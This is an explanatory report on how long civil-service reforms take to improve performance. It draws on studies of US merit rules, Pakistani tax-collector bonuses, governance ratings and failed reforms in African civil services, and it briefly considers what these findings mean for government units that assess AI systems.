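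The study compares cities already under the merit rules with cities not yet under them, from four years before the rules took effect to eight years after. The reform cut delivery errors by 15 to 20 per cent. In the appendix to the published version, Aneja and Xu report a main estimate of about 18 per cent, with a margin of error from roughly 4 to 30 per cent. It is therefore fairly certain that the reform reduced errors, but uncertain by how much.

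The two groups of cities were very different to begin with. A typical post office outside the reform had four or five staff, while those in the first wave had about 200 more. Big cities might have improved for other reasons, such as better telegraph and rail links. Aneja and Xu let offices of different sizes follow different trends, and also dropped the first-wave cities and then whole states one at a time, without much change in the result. Errors were not already falling faster in the reformed cities before the rules arrived. (The evidence for this is thinner for the 1883 wave, because the tallies start in 1879 and the one for 1881 is missing.)

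After the rules were introduced, a gap opened between the two groups, widened gradually until roughly the fifth year, and then levelled out. The pattern looks similar for cities reformed in 1883 and in 1893, so it is less likely that some other event of either decade produced it. The gradual growth makes it hard to name the first year of improvement, but cities evidently got part of the benefit well before they got all of it.

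### Why errors fell

Aneja and Xu initially thought that better recruits might explain the gains, according to the American Economic Association. To test this against the alternatives, they wrote down a simple model of a post office:

Q = (1 − p) × Y

Here Y is the amount of mail the staff process, p is the probability that they misdirect a piece, and Q is the amount that reaches the right place. The number of errors is p × Y. How much mail the staff can process depends on how many and how good they are. So errors might fall because an office has more staff, better staff or less mail, or because the same people make fewer mistakes.

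The evidence gave little support to the first three explanations. Staff numbers rose by 1 to 4 per cent, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Mail volume, if anything, rose. New recruits resembled the old ones in age, literacy and birthplace. These are crude measures of quality (about 90 per cent of recruits could read and write), but better recruits could not have done much in the early years, because patronage appointees still held half the jobs in the average reformed office five years after the reform. By the renewal formula, that implies annual replacement of about 13 per cent.

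The remaining factor is the productivity of existing staff. In the cities reformed in 1883, mail handled per carrier rose 8 to 10 per cent and the cost per piece fell 10 to 12 per cent.

The most likely reason is that fewer of them lost their jobs after elections. Across all the cities, 18 per cent of postal workers left in an average year. The reform cut this by four to five percentage points. (The fall is 13 points in the published version, which covers only the two main waves.) Nearly all of the reduction came in presidential election years, when it was about eight points. Patronage appointees already in post when the rules arrived became more likely to stay, as did those who had passed an examination.

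Errors, too, fell mainly in presidential election years, when the reform lowered the error rate by about 0.16. In other years it lowered the rate by about 0.03, against an average of 0.35, and that could easily be chance. Before the reform, offices lost many of their experienced clerks in presidential election years and had to train new ones. The average postal worker had only 1.4 years of experience, and the reform raised that by 0.6 to 0.7 years.

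The lag therefore depends partly on when the next election falls. Cities reformed in 1883 faced a presidential election the following year. The cities that President Harrison added in January 1893 didn't face one until 1896, although a new party took office within weeks of his order, so the order may have prevented some dismissals that spring. In a year without an election or a change of party, customers might have noticed no difference between a reformed post office and an unreformed one. The gap probably grew gradually because clerks who kept their jobs through an election became a little better at them each year.

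The sources disagree about what protected these workers. Aneja and Xu write that the act shielded them from arbitrary dismissal. Moreira and Pérez quote the Civil Service Commission's statement in 1883 that the power to remove people for partisan reasons "remains unchanged", except that nobody could lose a job for refusing to campaign or contribute. Ornaghi (2019), in *Civil Service Reforms*, writes that protection from partisan dismissal was in place by the end of the 1890s. If the Commission was right about 1883, much of the early protection must have come from the examinations, which made dismissals less rewarding, as they did in the customs service. An entrance examination would then slowly change who works in an office, but make the existing staff's jobs safer from the day it begins.

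### Why the customs service saw no such gain

The customs results do not fit this explanation well. The reform reduced turnover in the customs districts by 27 per cent, about as much as in the post offices (25 to 28 per cent). If performance improves because experienced staff stay, customs revenue per dollar should have risen too.

One difference is that the post office rules covered every clerk and carrier, so postmasters had no exempt posts to fill, whereas customs collectors did. Moreira and Pérez estimate that the number of customs employees in exempt posts rose by 62 per cent. They also estimate that the number of clerks, examiners, inspectors and others in technical posts that required an examination fell by about 20 per cent, though this figure is less certain. So the customs districts kept their experienced staff for longer but probably had fewer people doing skilled work.

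The two studies also used different measures, and an improvement in accuracy could lower an error count without changing revenue per dollar. Each letter a careless clerk sends to the wrong city adds one to the error count, but a careless customs officer who overcharges one importer and undercharges the next may leave total revenue unchanged.

But the main reason the two results conflict may be the number of offices. With only eleven reformed districts, the customs study could have missed a gain as large as the Post Office's. The Post Office study is nearly as uninformative when restricted to the reform's first wave, which reached 23 cities. Aneja and Xu then get a similar central estimate, about 20 per cent fewer errors, but the margin of error runs from 45 per cent fewer to 17 per cent more. Without the cities that Harrison added, they could not have shown that the reform worked. The Post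 Office result therefore deserves more weight on whether protecting staff can improve performance. The customs result is a reason to doubt that it does so everywhere, particularly where managers can get around the rules when hiring.

### Merit rules in police departments

Ornaghi found a similar pattern in American police departments nearly a century later. Several states required a town's police department to adopt a merit system once the town's population passed a threshold. Before that, the mayor could hire and fire officers at will. Under the merit system, officers already in post stayed, a semi-independent commission ran examinations for hiring and promotion, and officers could be fired only for just cause.

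Towns slightly above the threshold should otherwise resemble towns slightly below it, so researchers can compare the two using a regression discontinuity design. Ornaghi did this for towns that the 1970 census placed on either side of the threshold. Over the following ten years, the crime rate was 45 per cent lower in the towns just above it. The effect grew gradually and stabilised after four to five years, about as long as in the post offices.

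Adoption and rollout took almost no time once a census showed that a town had passed the population threshold. The protections became enforceable in court when the official counts came out, whether or not the town had set up its commission. But about half of these states used only the federal census, so a town that passed the threshold in 1961 could have waited until 1970 for the reform.

Better recruits do not seem to explain the result here either. Spending, staff numbers, and officers' age, education and military service were the same on both sides of the threshold. Ornaghi argues that the rules worked by reducing political interference. In support, she finds that crime fell further in states where the merit system also covered the police chief, and that the effect disappeared after 1980. By then the Supreme Court had made political dismissals illegal for nearly all municipal employees,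 including those in towns below the threshold.

It is less clear that the police departments improved by keeping experienced officers. Moreira and Pérez note that an earlier version of the study found no effect on turnover, although it could not measure departures after local elections separately. Officers who no longer feared the mayor may instead have changed their priorities. Property crime fell but violent crime did not, and the police solved a larger share of violent crimes.

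A fall of 45 per cent is surprisingly large for a change that altered neither budgets nor staff. Police departments also report their own crime figures. Ornaghi argues that differences in reporting are unlikely to explain the result. Even so, the size of the benefit from merit rules is less certain than its existence or rough timing.

### Paying tax collectors for what they collect

Modern experiments test narrower changes and can assign them to offices at random. *Tax Farming Redux*, by Khan, Khwaja and Olken, describes one of the largest. The researchers worked with the provincial government of Punjab, Pakistan, which divides its cities into 482 property-tax areas called circles, each run by a team of three officials. For two financial years, teams in 218 circles, about 550 people, could earn bonuses.

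In the simplest scheme, a team received a share of whatever it collected above a benchmark based on its circle's past revenue:

bonus = rate × (revenue − benchmark)

A team that beat its benchmark shared a bonus of between 20 and 40 per cent of the excess, while a team that missed it got no bonus but kept its salary. At a rate of 30 per cent, a team that beat its benchmark by 1 million rupees would share 300,000 rupees. Many of the officials were able to double their salaries.

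By the end of the second year, revenue in the circles with bonuses was about 10 per cent higher than in the others. The schemes differed a good deal, though. Tax collected for the current year rose by:

- about 16 per cent where the bonus depended only on revenue;
- about 8 per cent where it also depended on taxpayers' satisfaction and the accuracy of assessments, as measured by an independent survey;
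- about 4 per cent, which may be chance, where a committee of senior officials ranked the teams.

The committee scheme imitated the way private firms reward complex work, where managers can consider things that no formula captures. But about six months after the experiment began, the committee published a formula that gave 40 per cent of the weight to revenue and only 10 per cent to a director's personal rating. The scheme did no better than the others on anything the researchers measured, and taxpayers rated the department's quality lower than in circles with no bonuses.

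The bonuses also pushed up bribes. Taxpayers in the circles with bonuses reported that the going rate for a bribe was about a third higher. Khan and colleagues explain this with a model of the bargain between an inspector and a property owner. For each rupee of tax they conceal, the owner saves a rupee but bears a cost a (the risk that officials seal the property, for example). The inspector bears a cost b, such as the risk of punishment, and gives up r, the bonus on that rupee. Concealing the tax makes the pair better off as long as

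a + b + r < 1

Suppose a and b add up to 0.8. Without a bonus, the inspector and the property owner collude. If r rises to 0.3, the total is 1.1, and the inspector gains more by reporting the property's true value. But if a and b add up to only 0.5, the total with the bonus is 0.8, so they still collude, and the owner has to pay a larger bribe to compensate the inspector for the lost bonus.

The survey fits this account. Most owners in the circles with bonuses saw no change in their tax bills and reported higher bribes. The extra revenue came from a small number of valuable properties that inspectors reassessed, correctly on average. Anecdotal evidence suggests that collectors already knew what many properties were worth and had used that knowledge to extract bribes. If so, the scheme could work within two years partly because the officials did not have to learn anything new.

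### Other experiments in developing countries

The same tax department also tried rewarding collectors with transfers to better locations, at no extra cost to the government. The International Growth Centre's *Civil service reform* (2019), a summary of research the centre supported, reports that collectors who could earn a transfer raised the growth rate of revenue by 44 to 80 per cent over two years. That is at least comparable with the bonuses, which raised it by 46 per cent on average.

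Closer monitoring has helped in some places. In a test in Paraguay, officials who advise farmers made more visits when a phone-based system monitored them, and the visits were no shorter or worse. In Uganda, monitoring teachers by text message improved attendance only when money was at stake and the head teacher was responsible for the reports.

Higher pay without conditions did worse. After Ghana raised police salaries, officers asked for bribes less often but demanded larger ones, and the total that drivers paid rose by 23 per cent.

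A Zambian experiment concerned recruits, not existing staff, but the timing of its results is unusually clear. The government stressed the prospect of promotion in some advertisements for community health jobs. After 18 months in post, people who had answered those advertisements were making 29 per cent more household visits than other recruits. Changes to recruitment can evidently produce results quickly when everyone being compared is new and nobody has to wait for the old staff to leave.

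Two other projects come closer to the work of central government. In Punjab, a team including Oriana Bandiera tried to help purchasing officers get better value for money through incentives and simpler procedures. To measure any improvement, they first had to build an online system to record what more than 1,500 public bodies were buying. In Ghana, researchers helped the government design and test training for civil servants. The civil service training centre changed its curriculum as a result, and people who had attended a workshop began training their colleagues. These are changes in practice, but the International Growth Centre gives no figure for any improvement in the ministries' work.

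| Reform | Months from its start to the measured effect | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Merit rules in US post offices | grew until about 60 | 15–20% fewer delivery errors |
| Merit rules in US customs districts | none found in 120 | no measurable gain in revenue per dollar |
| Merit rules in US police departments | grew until 48–60 | crime rate 45% lower over ten years |
| Pakistani tax bonus for revenue alone | 24 | 16% more current-year tax |
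| Pakistani tax bonus for revenue, satisfaction and accuracy | 24 | 8% more current-year tax |
| Pakistani tax bonus decided by senior officials | 24 | no clear gain |
| Better postings for successful Pakistani tax collectors | 24 | growth in revenue 44–80% higher |
| Promotion prospects for Zambian health recruits | 18 | 29% more household visits |

For the experiments, the months are counted to when researchers reported a result, so the effect may have begun earlier. None of the figures include the time it took to agree on the reform and set it up. In Punjab, the tax experiments date from 2010 and the first bonus year was 2011–12, so preparation may have taken about a year.

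### Whether the short lags would carry over to work on AI

An official who judges whether a new AI model is safe to release does a very different job from a letter carrier. Nobody can count the official's correct judgements each day, and a serious mistake might not come to light for years, or might come to light only once. This matters most for performance pay. The Pakistani bonuses worked best when they rewarded a single number, and the version that left most room for judgement achieved least. Paying AI evaluators for each assessment would probably increase the number of assessments, but not necessarily their quality. African governments that tried to link rewards to performance across the whole civil service have also had much less success than the Pakistani tax department.

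The International Growth Centre describes similar findings from a study of over 6,000 government projects in Nigeria. Organisations that gave officials more autonomy completed more projects and did them better. Performance incentives seemed counterproductive where good performance was a matter of opinion. The study shows only an association, and organisations may give staff more autonomy because they are already well run. But carrying out the projects in a government's budget is closer to what policy ministries do than sorting mail is.

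Managers can judge staff better when their choices affect their own work. Rana (2015), also summarised by the International Growth Centre, found that senior officials in Punjab who could choose which juniors to promote generally chose on merit. They used their private knowledge of the juniors' work and tended to bring the best ones into their own teams. The head of an AI unit who could pick staff this way might improve the unit quickly without scoring anyone's work, though the study does not report when results improved.

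The quick reforms mostly relied on knowledge that officials already had. The post offices stopped dismissing experienced clerks, and the Pakistani bonuses gave inspectors a reason to report what they knew. If nobody in a ministry can assess a frontier AI system, keeping the current staff for longer or paying them more will not give it that ability. The ministry would have to train or hire people, and the evidence on training reviewed here does not include a measured lag.

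The Post Office result is more encouraging where the government already has the right people. A unit that loses its few AI specialists after every election, or to a round of cuts, could benefit from protecting them as soon as the next election or round of cuts. By the same reasoning, removing protections, as the US government has been doing since 2025, could do damage within a few years. However, Aneja and Xu studied rank-and-file workers providing a basic service, and they expect the gains from insulating officials to vary with seniority and with how much an agency's mission depends on party politics. AI policy is likely to involve senior officials and contested choices, so ministers may have better reasons for replacing people there than politicians had for replacing letter carriers.

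Some of the work AI creates for governments will be routine, such as processing export licences for advanced chips, logging incident reports and answering companies' questions before a deadline. An agency can count all of these tasks, and reforms of pay, supervision or job security might plausibly improve performance on them within about two years of starting.

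## How fast whole governments have improved

The post offices and police departments took about five years to get the full benefit of merit rules, and Pakistan's tax collectors responded within two. Those are single services, and whole governments seem to move much more slowly. An influential estimate comes from Pritchett and de Weijer (2010), in *Fragile States*, a background paper for the World Bank. They conclude that the time a fragile state needs to reach solid governance is "measured in decades, not years". (A fragile state, in their sense, lacks the will or the ability to carry out a state's core functions.)

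### A distance divided by a speed

Pritchett and de Weijer used the bureaucratic quality rating from the International Country Risk Guide, a commercial publication that scores countries from 0 (Somalia) to 4 (Singapore). They set the threshold for a "good enough" bureaucracy at 2.5, about the level of Kenya or Malawi. Eighteen fragile states averaged 1, so they needed to gain an average of 1.5 points to reach it.

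They then tried several speeds, mostly calculated from the ratings for 1985 to 2009. The fastest was Guyana's. It rose from 0 to 3 over those 24 years, or 0.125 points a year, which gives

1.5 ÷ 0.125 = 12 years

| Assumed pace | Points a year | Years from 1 to 2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fragile states, 1985–2009 | below zero | never |
| Average non-fragile country | 0.013 | 116 |
| Fragile states since independence | 0.02 | 75 |
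| Average of the fastest twenty countries | 0.075 | 20 |
| Guyana | 0.125 | 12 |

Nobody rated these bureaucracies in 1960, so the estimate of how fast they have improved since independence rests on an assumption. Pritchett and de Weijer assume that a typical fragile state started at zero and took fifty years to reach 1, an average gain of 0.02 points a year. If it started above zero, it has improved even more slowly.

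The 116-year figure comes from an average of countries that improved and countries that got worse. The average also includes some countries, such as Singapore and Israel, that were already at 4 and could not rise further. The "never" partly reflects selection, as the paper points out, because a country is more likely to count as fragile if it has recently got worse.

They repeated the exercise with the World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators, which combine many surveys and expert assessments on a scale from roughly −2.5 to 2.5. On government effectiveness, which covers public services and the civil service, fragile states averaged −1.18 and the threshold was 0.5. Fragile states would take 36 years to reach the threshold at the average pace of the fastest twenty countries, and 13 years at the pace of the fastest country that crossed it.

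Restricting the comparison to countries that crossed the threshold matters. On another indicator, regulatory quality, Iraq improved faster than any other country between 1996 and 2008, but its score only rose from disastrous to very bad. Romania, which did cross the threshold, improved less than half as fast.

### How the projections became history

The World Bank published these numbers in its World Development Report for 2011 but changed their meaning, presenting them as the time countries had taken to improve. According to the report's second part, *Lessons from National and International Responses*, the fastest twenty countries took an average of 20 years to achieve functioning bureaucratic quality. An accompanying table gives 36 years for government effectiveness.

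The figures are projections for a hypothetical country that starts where the average fragile state was and sustains another country's pace of improvement. The data behind the 36-year figure covered only twelve years, and some of the fastest improvers on these indicators never reached the threshold.

The World Bank concluded more broadly that the fastest transformations have taken a generation, citing South Korea as an example. It said no country was likely to manage one in three to five years, the usual planning period for national leaders and donors. That seems right for the countries it had in mind. But it also thought transformations had been getting faster, since earlier ones commonly took a century or more.

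### Later estimates

Newer work suggests that the typical pace is even slower. Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock (2016), in *The Big Stuck in State Capability for Policy Implementation*, combined three sets of ratings to score 102 developing countries from 0 to 10. They set the threshold for "strong" capability at 6.5, just above Uruguay's score, and found that only eight countries had reached it. Capability declined in 70 of the 102 countries between 1996 and about 2012.

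Even the good performers improved slowly. A country at the 90th percentile gained 0.032 points a year, and at that pace a country rated 4 would need 78 years to reach 6.5. On the same scale, Pritchett and de Weijer's fastest twenty countries improved about six times as fast. Some of the difference probably comes from the periods covered, because scores based on the International Country Risk Guide fell on average after 1996. Averaging several ratings also removes some countries that seemed to improve quickly on one rating by luck.

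Pritchett's *Exits from the Four-Lane Highway to National Development* (2025), which uses data up to 2022, reports a few substantial gains in government capability in Asia. On a scale from 1 to 100, Indonesia gained nearly 12 points in 26 years, while China and Viet Nam each gained about 8. Bangladesh gained less than one, despite rapid economic growth. Pritchett calls capability a "stock" variable, meaning that it usually accumulates gradually, though a revolution can destroy it quickly.

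These studies rely on World Bank scores, whose global average was until recently fixed at zero every year, so the scores would have shown no change if every government had improved by the same amount. Jiang, Jain and colleagues (2025) removed that restriction in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* and recalculated the scores back to 1996. In the new scores, average government effectiveness rose until about 2016 and fell slightly after 2020. Nearly two-thirds of economies had a higher score in 2024 than in 2004.

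Most of these gains were too small to be sure of. On a typical indicator, only about 7 per cent of economies improved by more than the margins of error over the twenty years. This test is demanding because the error ranges for the first and last years must not overlap, so a government could improve noticeably and still fail it.

### What the ratings miss

All of these figures are based on perceptions. An expert who reads that a country is booming may well give its bureaucracy a higher rating, and Pritchett and de Weijer concede that a rating may reward a government for having the approved organisational forms, whether or not they work. Improvements can also show up late, because some of the World Bank's sources appear only every few years and the Bank reuses the old values in between.

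Performance can be measured directly. In an experiment that Andrews and colleagues describe, researchers posted ten wrongly addressed letters to each of 159 countries, all of which had agreed to return such mail within 30 days. Finland, Norway and Uruguay returned every letter within 90 days, while 25 countries returned none. The experiment measured performance only once, so someone would have to repeat it to find out how fast post offices improve.

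Long-run averages also hide bursts of improvement. India gained 4.6 points on Pritchett's measure between 1996 and 2022, but it gained about 7.5 in the last ten of those years, so it must have lost about 3 before that. Indonesia also sped up. It would need roughly another forty years to reach the top fifth of countries at its average pace since 1996, but about twenty at the pace of its last decade.

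Guyana may be the most misleading case, since the twelve-year estimate depends on it. Andrews and colleagues list it among the countries whose capability fell rapidly after 1996. Their measure is broader than bureaucratic quality, but the contrast suggests that much of Guyana's rise came early. If all three points came in the eleven years before 1996, the pace was 0.27 points a year, and rising from 1 to 2.5 would take five and a half years, not twelve. However, the later decline makes Guyana weak evidence that such rapid gains last.

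Bursts of improvement may last, however. *Institutional change and persistence* (Savoia, Sen and Tagem, 2024) examined two centuries of data on 161 countries and found that measures of the rule of law and property rights did not tend to return to a fixed level after a shock. The paper did not study bureaucracies, which may behave differently.

None of these numbers measures time from a decision to reform, which is the biggest problem with using them to estimate a payoff lag. A country's rating can rise because a war ends or oil money arrives, and a reform can improve one service without changing the national rating. An 18 per cent fall in misdirected mail in the 1890s, for example, probably wouldn't have persuaded an expert to raise the whole federal government's rating by one point out of four. So the five years for the post offices and the decades in these projections can both be correct.

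### Colombia, 2002 to 2008

Colombia is a useful case because its government's rating and some of its results improved together. In 2002 a new administration abandoned four years of negotiations with the FARC, the country's main rebel group, and set out to bring the whole country under state control. By 2008, according to the World Bank, the national homicide rate had fallen from 70 to 36 per 100,000 people, and kidnappings had fallen by 83 per cent. Colombia's score for government effectiveness rose from −0.40 to 0.13.

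That is 0.088 points a year, nearly twice the average pace of the twenty fastest countries in Pritchett and de Weijer's calculation. A state that sustained the faster pace could get from the fragile average to the threshold in 19 years instead of 36.

The political conditions were unusual. Many Colombians blamed the FARC for the failure of the talks, so a tougher policy had broad support. The government consulted business groups and then taxed the richest taxpayers to fund it. The armed forces grew from about 300,000 to more than 400,000 in five years. In the least secure areas, a new agency reporting to the presidency put military, police and civilian staff in the same offices to write joint plans.

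Protecting the main roads brought quick and visible results, but other parts of the state lagged. The government reformed the courts more slowly, and they struggled with the extra cases that better policing produced. Investigators were looking into evidence that soldiers had killed innocent young men and presented them as rebels. In Medellín, the homicide rate nearly tripled between 2007 and 2009, after years of decline.

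Colombia's longer record was much less impressive. Andrews and colleagues calculated that at its average rate of improvement since 1996, it would need 56 years to reach strong capability. The six-year figure may also understate how long the gains took, because cities such as Cali and Bogotá had begun their own programmes against violence in the 1990s. An unknown part of the gains came from more soldiers and more money, so the figure is not a reliable measure of how fast civil-service reform works. Colombia's experience does show that a government with public support, new revenue and a narrow priority can get large results within one or two terms of office.

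### Governments that already rate well

The governments most likely to matter for frontier AI have already passed the threshold of 0.5 for government effectiveness. Their World Bank scores, collected in *G20*, a table of the group's members, are 1.10 for the United States, 1.02 for Britain and 0.68 for China. These are not fragile states, and the estimate of "decades, not years" to reach the threshold does not apply to them.

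They do have room to improve. In a separate index of government performance, Britain fell to 21st of 133 countries in 2026 and the United States to 26th, according to PR Newswire's *Global Governance Performance Hits Five-Year High, But Fiscal Pressures Remain* (2026). The Chandler Institute of Governance (2025), which produces the index, had ranked China 41st the year before and found that its score had risen every year since 2021. (A fall in rank does not mean that a government got worse, since others may simply have overtaken it.)

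The United States would need a smaller gain to match Canada, whose score in the same World Bank table is 1.43, a third of a point above the American one. At the average pace of the fastest twenty countries, the United States would reach that score in about seven years, and at Colombia's pace in about four. But most of the countries that improved this fast started much lower, and a rich state may not be able to match their pace.

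*Economic reform and political stagnation*, a study of 81 countries from 1985 to 2018, found that most countries with weak economic institutions changed faster than those with strong ones. *Do We See Convergence in Institutions?* (Savoia and Sen, 2016) looked at legal, bureaucratic and administrative quality from the 1970s to 2010 and found that countries with poor institutions slowly caught up, though perhaps only for a time. Part of this could be an artefact of the ratings, because a country near the top of a scale has little room to rise and one near the bottom has little room to fall.

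Rich states may improve faster because they already have educated staff, working tax systems and long experience of running large organisations. The World Bank notes that most of Europe and Japan transformed their institutions quickly and smoothly after the Second World War, and credits their long institutional history and high levels of physical and human capital. But they were rebuilding after an external war, which differs from improving a government that already works tolerably well.

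A rich state's national rating will probably rise more slowly than Colombia's did, because it has fewer problems that outsiders would notice. But a national average is a poor guide to what one agency can do. In 2014 India put a spacecraft into orbit around Mars while its government struggled to deliver schooling and water. Andrews and colleagues argue that individual organisations can build capability even where national conditions are unfavourable. A government that needed a few excellent teams to assess AI systems wouldn't have to wait for its tax offices and hospitals to improve.

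## Why reforms fail to take hold or are undone

Civil-service reforms often produce no payoff, or one that later disappears, but any estimate of the payoff lag assumes that a payoff will come. Williams (2026), in *What Does Reform Look Like?*, traced what became of the 131 reforms in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa and Zambia. None met all its goals, though almost all met some.

### What became of 131 reforms

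The reforms span 173 country-years, mostly in the three decades to 2019. For *The Puzzle of Reform* and the chapters that follow it, Williams used nearly 1,000 documents and interviewed 51 senior officials who had designed or run reforms. In Ghana and Zambia he also interviewed 33 junior officials who had experienced them. He looked for every attempt to improve performance across a civil service, including obscure ones that ended quickly, because well-known cases may be unusually good or bad. The reforms overlap (a country had 3.8 under way at once, on average), so he warns that another researcher could count many more or far fewer.

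The finding that no reform met all its goals makes the reforms look less successful than they were, because reformers promise so much. Ghana's programme of 1994 to 2001, for example, set out to improve efficiency, work ethic and service in every ministry. Anand Rajaram, who managed the World Bank's public-sector work in Africa, told Williams that a board has little reason to approve a project with modest aims. He thought a reform that achieved half of what it promised had done fine. Williams does not estimate the size of the gains, because nobody measured performance across these civil services before and after the reforms. A planner can conclude that a reform will probably bring some of the promised benefit but not all of it, and cannot predict how much.

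The clearest failures were the 34 attempts to tie officials' rewards to their individual performance. Only two paid different amounts for different results. Kenya gave staff in its best-scoring ministry an extra month's salary for several years, and South Africa linked senior managers' bonuses to their ratings until nearly all of them were getting bonuses. No scheme penalised poor performers, and none of the 34 lasted in its intended form.

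Williams thinks the schemes failed because much of what officials do cannot be specified at the start of the year and measured at the end. Sylvester Obong'o, a senior Kenyan official and researcher, told him that about 90 per cent of his own work fell outside his formal targets. A supervisor who scored only the targets would punish people for doing the rest of their jobs, so most supervisors gave everybody good marks. Where the government insisted on strict measurement, officials chose targets they could easily hit. Some officials also lacked the means to meet their targets. Nigerian ministers who missed theirs pointed out that the government had not released their budgets.

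Rich countries have had similar trouble. By 2019, 32 of the OECD's 37 mostly rich members had some version of these schemes for senior managers. In the 1980s, more than 95 per cent of managers in most such schemes received a rating of "fully satisfactory" or better. Britain's plan to link some senior officials' raises to performance could easily produce similarly inflated ratings. The Pakistani tax bonuses did work, but they ran for two years and rewarded a result the province could measure in rupees. Williams's evidence concerns whether a government can sustain such a scheme across its whole civil service.

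### Zambia's capacity-building programme

In 1993 Zambia began a reform meant to cut a quarter of its civil servants and pay the rest better. It cut fewer than planned and saved little. Some hospitals kept their surgeons but lost the staff who cleared the operating rooms. Many officials concluded that the civil service lacked equipment and resources, and the next reform, the Public Service Capacity Building Programme, set out to supply them. It began in 2000, with three phases planned until 2013. It was expected to cost $45 million, with Zambia's government paying $1 million and foreign donors the rest.

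One part of the programme was a fund for small projects that could improve services quickly. An internal review found that 15 of the 38 projects it paid for had a visible effect. Only one innovation, a set of mobile education laboratories, reportedly outlasted the money. Ministries asked for so many vehicles that officials joked that the initials PSCAP stood for "please sir, can I have another Pajero". (The shortage of vehicles was real, as Williams points out.)

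Another part of Zambia's programme tried to tie rewards and penalties to the yearly staff appraisal, but external reviews in 2005 and 2008 found that the appraisal carried neither. The programme also moved permanent secretaries, the officials who run ministries, from permanent jobs to three-year contracts, which the government was supposed to renew based on performance. But nobody set them proper targets, and they did not even have job descriptions, so the change made them less secure without the measures meant to make them perform better. The contracts still suited politicians, who gained leverage over their most senior officials.

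The programme ended in 2005, after its first phase, so anyone who had planned around results from the third phase would have waited five years without getting them.

Better management might not have saved the fund. Ghana ran a similar one in the 1990s under a charismatic head of the civil service. Its committee approved only one of the first five applications, then trained ministries to write better ones. Williams describes the wider programme as close to an ideal case, yet one review of the fund found little overall improvement in performance.

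### Reform as a one-off project

Besides the focus on formal rules, Williams blames the habit of running reform as a one-off project, with its own name, budget, team and often an end date. Projects reward people for introducing a new process, because a funder can check that it exists. Making the process work takes longer and is harder to show. A senior official in Ghana described colleagues finishing phase one and moving on to phase two without checking whether anyone was using what they had built. Staff who see this may expect the next system to lapse too, which gives them little reason to take it seriously and makes it more likely to lapse.

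Service charters publish what a ministry offers and how long each service should take. In Zambia, the World Bank's completion reports described them as "adopted and institutionalized" in eight ministries and cited the Ministry of Lands as a success. But a senior official who had helped introduce the charters told Williams that they tended to work for a year or two and then drop off rapidly, and he gave the same ministry as his example.

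| Change | How long it operated | What happened to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance contracts for Nigerian ministers | about a year | no minister met the agreed targets |
| Service charters in Zambian ministries | one or two years | ministries stopped using them |
| Extra month's pay for Kenya's best-scoring ministry | several years | delays and distortions, then neglect |
| Yearly scoring of management in South African departments | 2011–2016 | low scorers objected to publication |
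| Performance agreements for the heads of Ghana's ministries | 2013 to at least 2019 | continued, with mostly symbolic rewards |

The explanation is plausible, but the six countries provide only a weak test of it. Nearly every reform had some features of a project and every one fell short, so there is hardly anything to compare them with. South Africa is the closest to a comparison case, since it took little donor money and set few end dates, but its reforms disappointed too. A senior official there said that the government still treated its policies as projects, renaming them when results did not come at once. He may be right, but an explanation broad enough to cover this case is difficult to disprove. Williams accepts that one-off projects may suit some changes.

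His alternative is for teams to keep improving their own work, with leaders encouraging them and removing obstacles. In the podcast *Why civil service reform fails (and what actually works)*, Phillips and Williams (2026) compare this to physical fitness, which fades if you stop exercising once you reach your target. The idea comes from what went right in the 131 reforms. For example, appraisal schemes never delivered lasting rewards, but some led officials to talk to their bosses for the first time about what their jobs were. Kenya's Rapid Results Initiatives gave a ministry a hundred days to fix one process or reach one goal, with coaches but usually no extra money.

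This approach should shorten the wait for a first result. In the Permit Office, one branch head could have clerks check each other's permits starting next month. That needs no law or instruction from headquarters, so adoption and rollout take almost no time in that branch. Kenya's hundred days suggest that a team can change how it works within a few months, though Williams does not report how soon the public got better service.

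Improving a whole government through willing teams would probably take much longer, because leaders cannot set a date by which the unwilling ones will follow. South Africa's "People First" campaign, which began in 1997, depended on departments adopting its principles themselves. Some, such as Home Affairs, transformed how they dealt with the public, while others only filed the reports. The approach also does not help when the obstacle is a rule that a team cannot change, such as a pay scale or a hiring freeze.

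Ghana tried a similar approach under Nana Agyekum-Dwamena, who became head of the civil service in 2014 and expected to have five years in the post. Williams reports gradual but meaningful improvements in many areas. Williams was doing research with the civil service at Agyekum-Dwamena's request, so an outside evaluation would be more convincing.

### What the World Bank's success rates measure

The World Bank has paid for far more reforms than Williams studied. *Public Sector Reform* (2008), by the Bank's independent evaluation group, assesses the support it gave between 1999 and 2006, using a database of more than 460 projects and in-depth studies of 19 countries. Countries that borrowed for reform usually got better at managing public money, collecting taxes and being open about what they did, but they did not usually get better at running the civil service. The evaluators thought this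 was partly because civil-service reformers, unlike financial reformers, had usually not studied the problem beforehand or chosen indicators to track.

Results seem much better in a later review, *Making Public Sector Reforms Work* (Bunse and Fritz 2012), which found that about 75 per cent of the Bank's public-sector projects over the previous decade were rated "moderately satisfactory" or better. But it also cites a 2011 evaluation that found overall progress on public-sector reform in only 47 per cent of the country programmes reviewed. Both figures include tax and financial reforms, so the rate for civil-service reform alone is probably lower.

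The two figures differ partly because a project can succeed without changing much. If its goal is to get a law passed or a computer system installed, it can earn a good rating before any official works differently. Bunse and Fritz add that many governments have reasons to start a reform, such as pleasing a lender, but find while carrying it out that the political damage outweighs the gains, and then abandon it or let it fade. The 75 per cent is therefore the chance that a project meets its own targets and should not be used as the chance that a government improves.

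However, some civil-service reforms that seemed to achieve nothing may have been unfinished when evaluators assessed them. The 2008 evaluation concedes that reforms take a long time to show their full effects, which makes outcomes hard to judge.

### Form without function, and too much weight too soon

Pritchett and de Weijer, whose projections for fragile states run to decades, describe two ways a reform can take years of work and leave an agency no more capable.

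In the first, which Pritchett and de Weijer call isomorphic mimicry, an agency copies the laws, job titles and organisation chart of a capable agency without doing what that agency does. Copying brings it money and legitimacy when the people who supply them can see these outward forms more easily than results. Officials then have little to gain by risking an unfamiliar approach that might work better.

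President Olusegun Obasanjo's government set up an agency called SERVICOM to improve Nigeria's public services and told every ministry to open a SERVICOM office. Joe Abah, a former head of Nigeria's Bureau of Public Sector Reforms, told Williams that the ministries put up the banners. Permanent secretaries then posted their most troublesome staff to the new offices and gave them no money. SERVICOM got some organisations to improve, but the number of offices was a poor guide to how many did.

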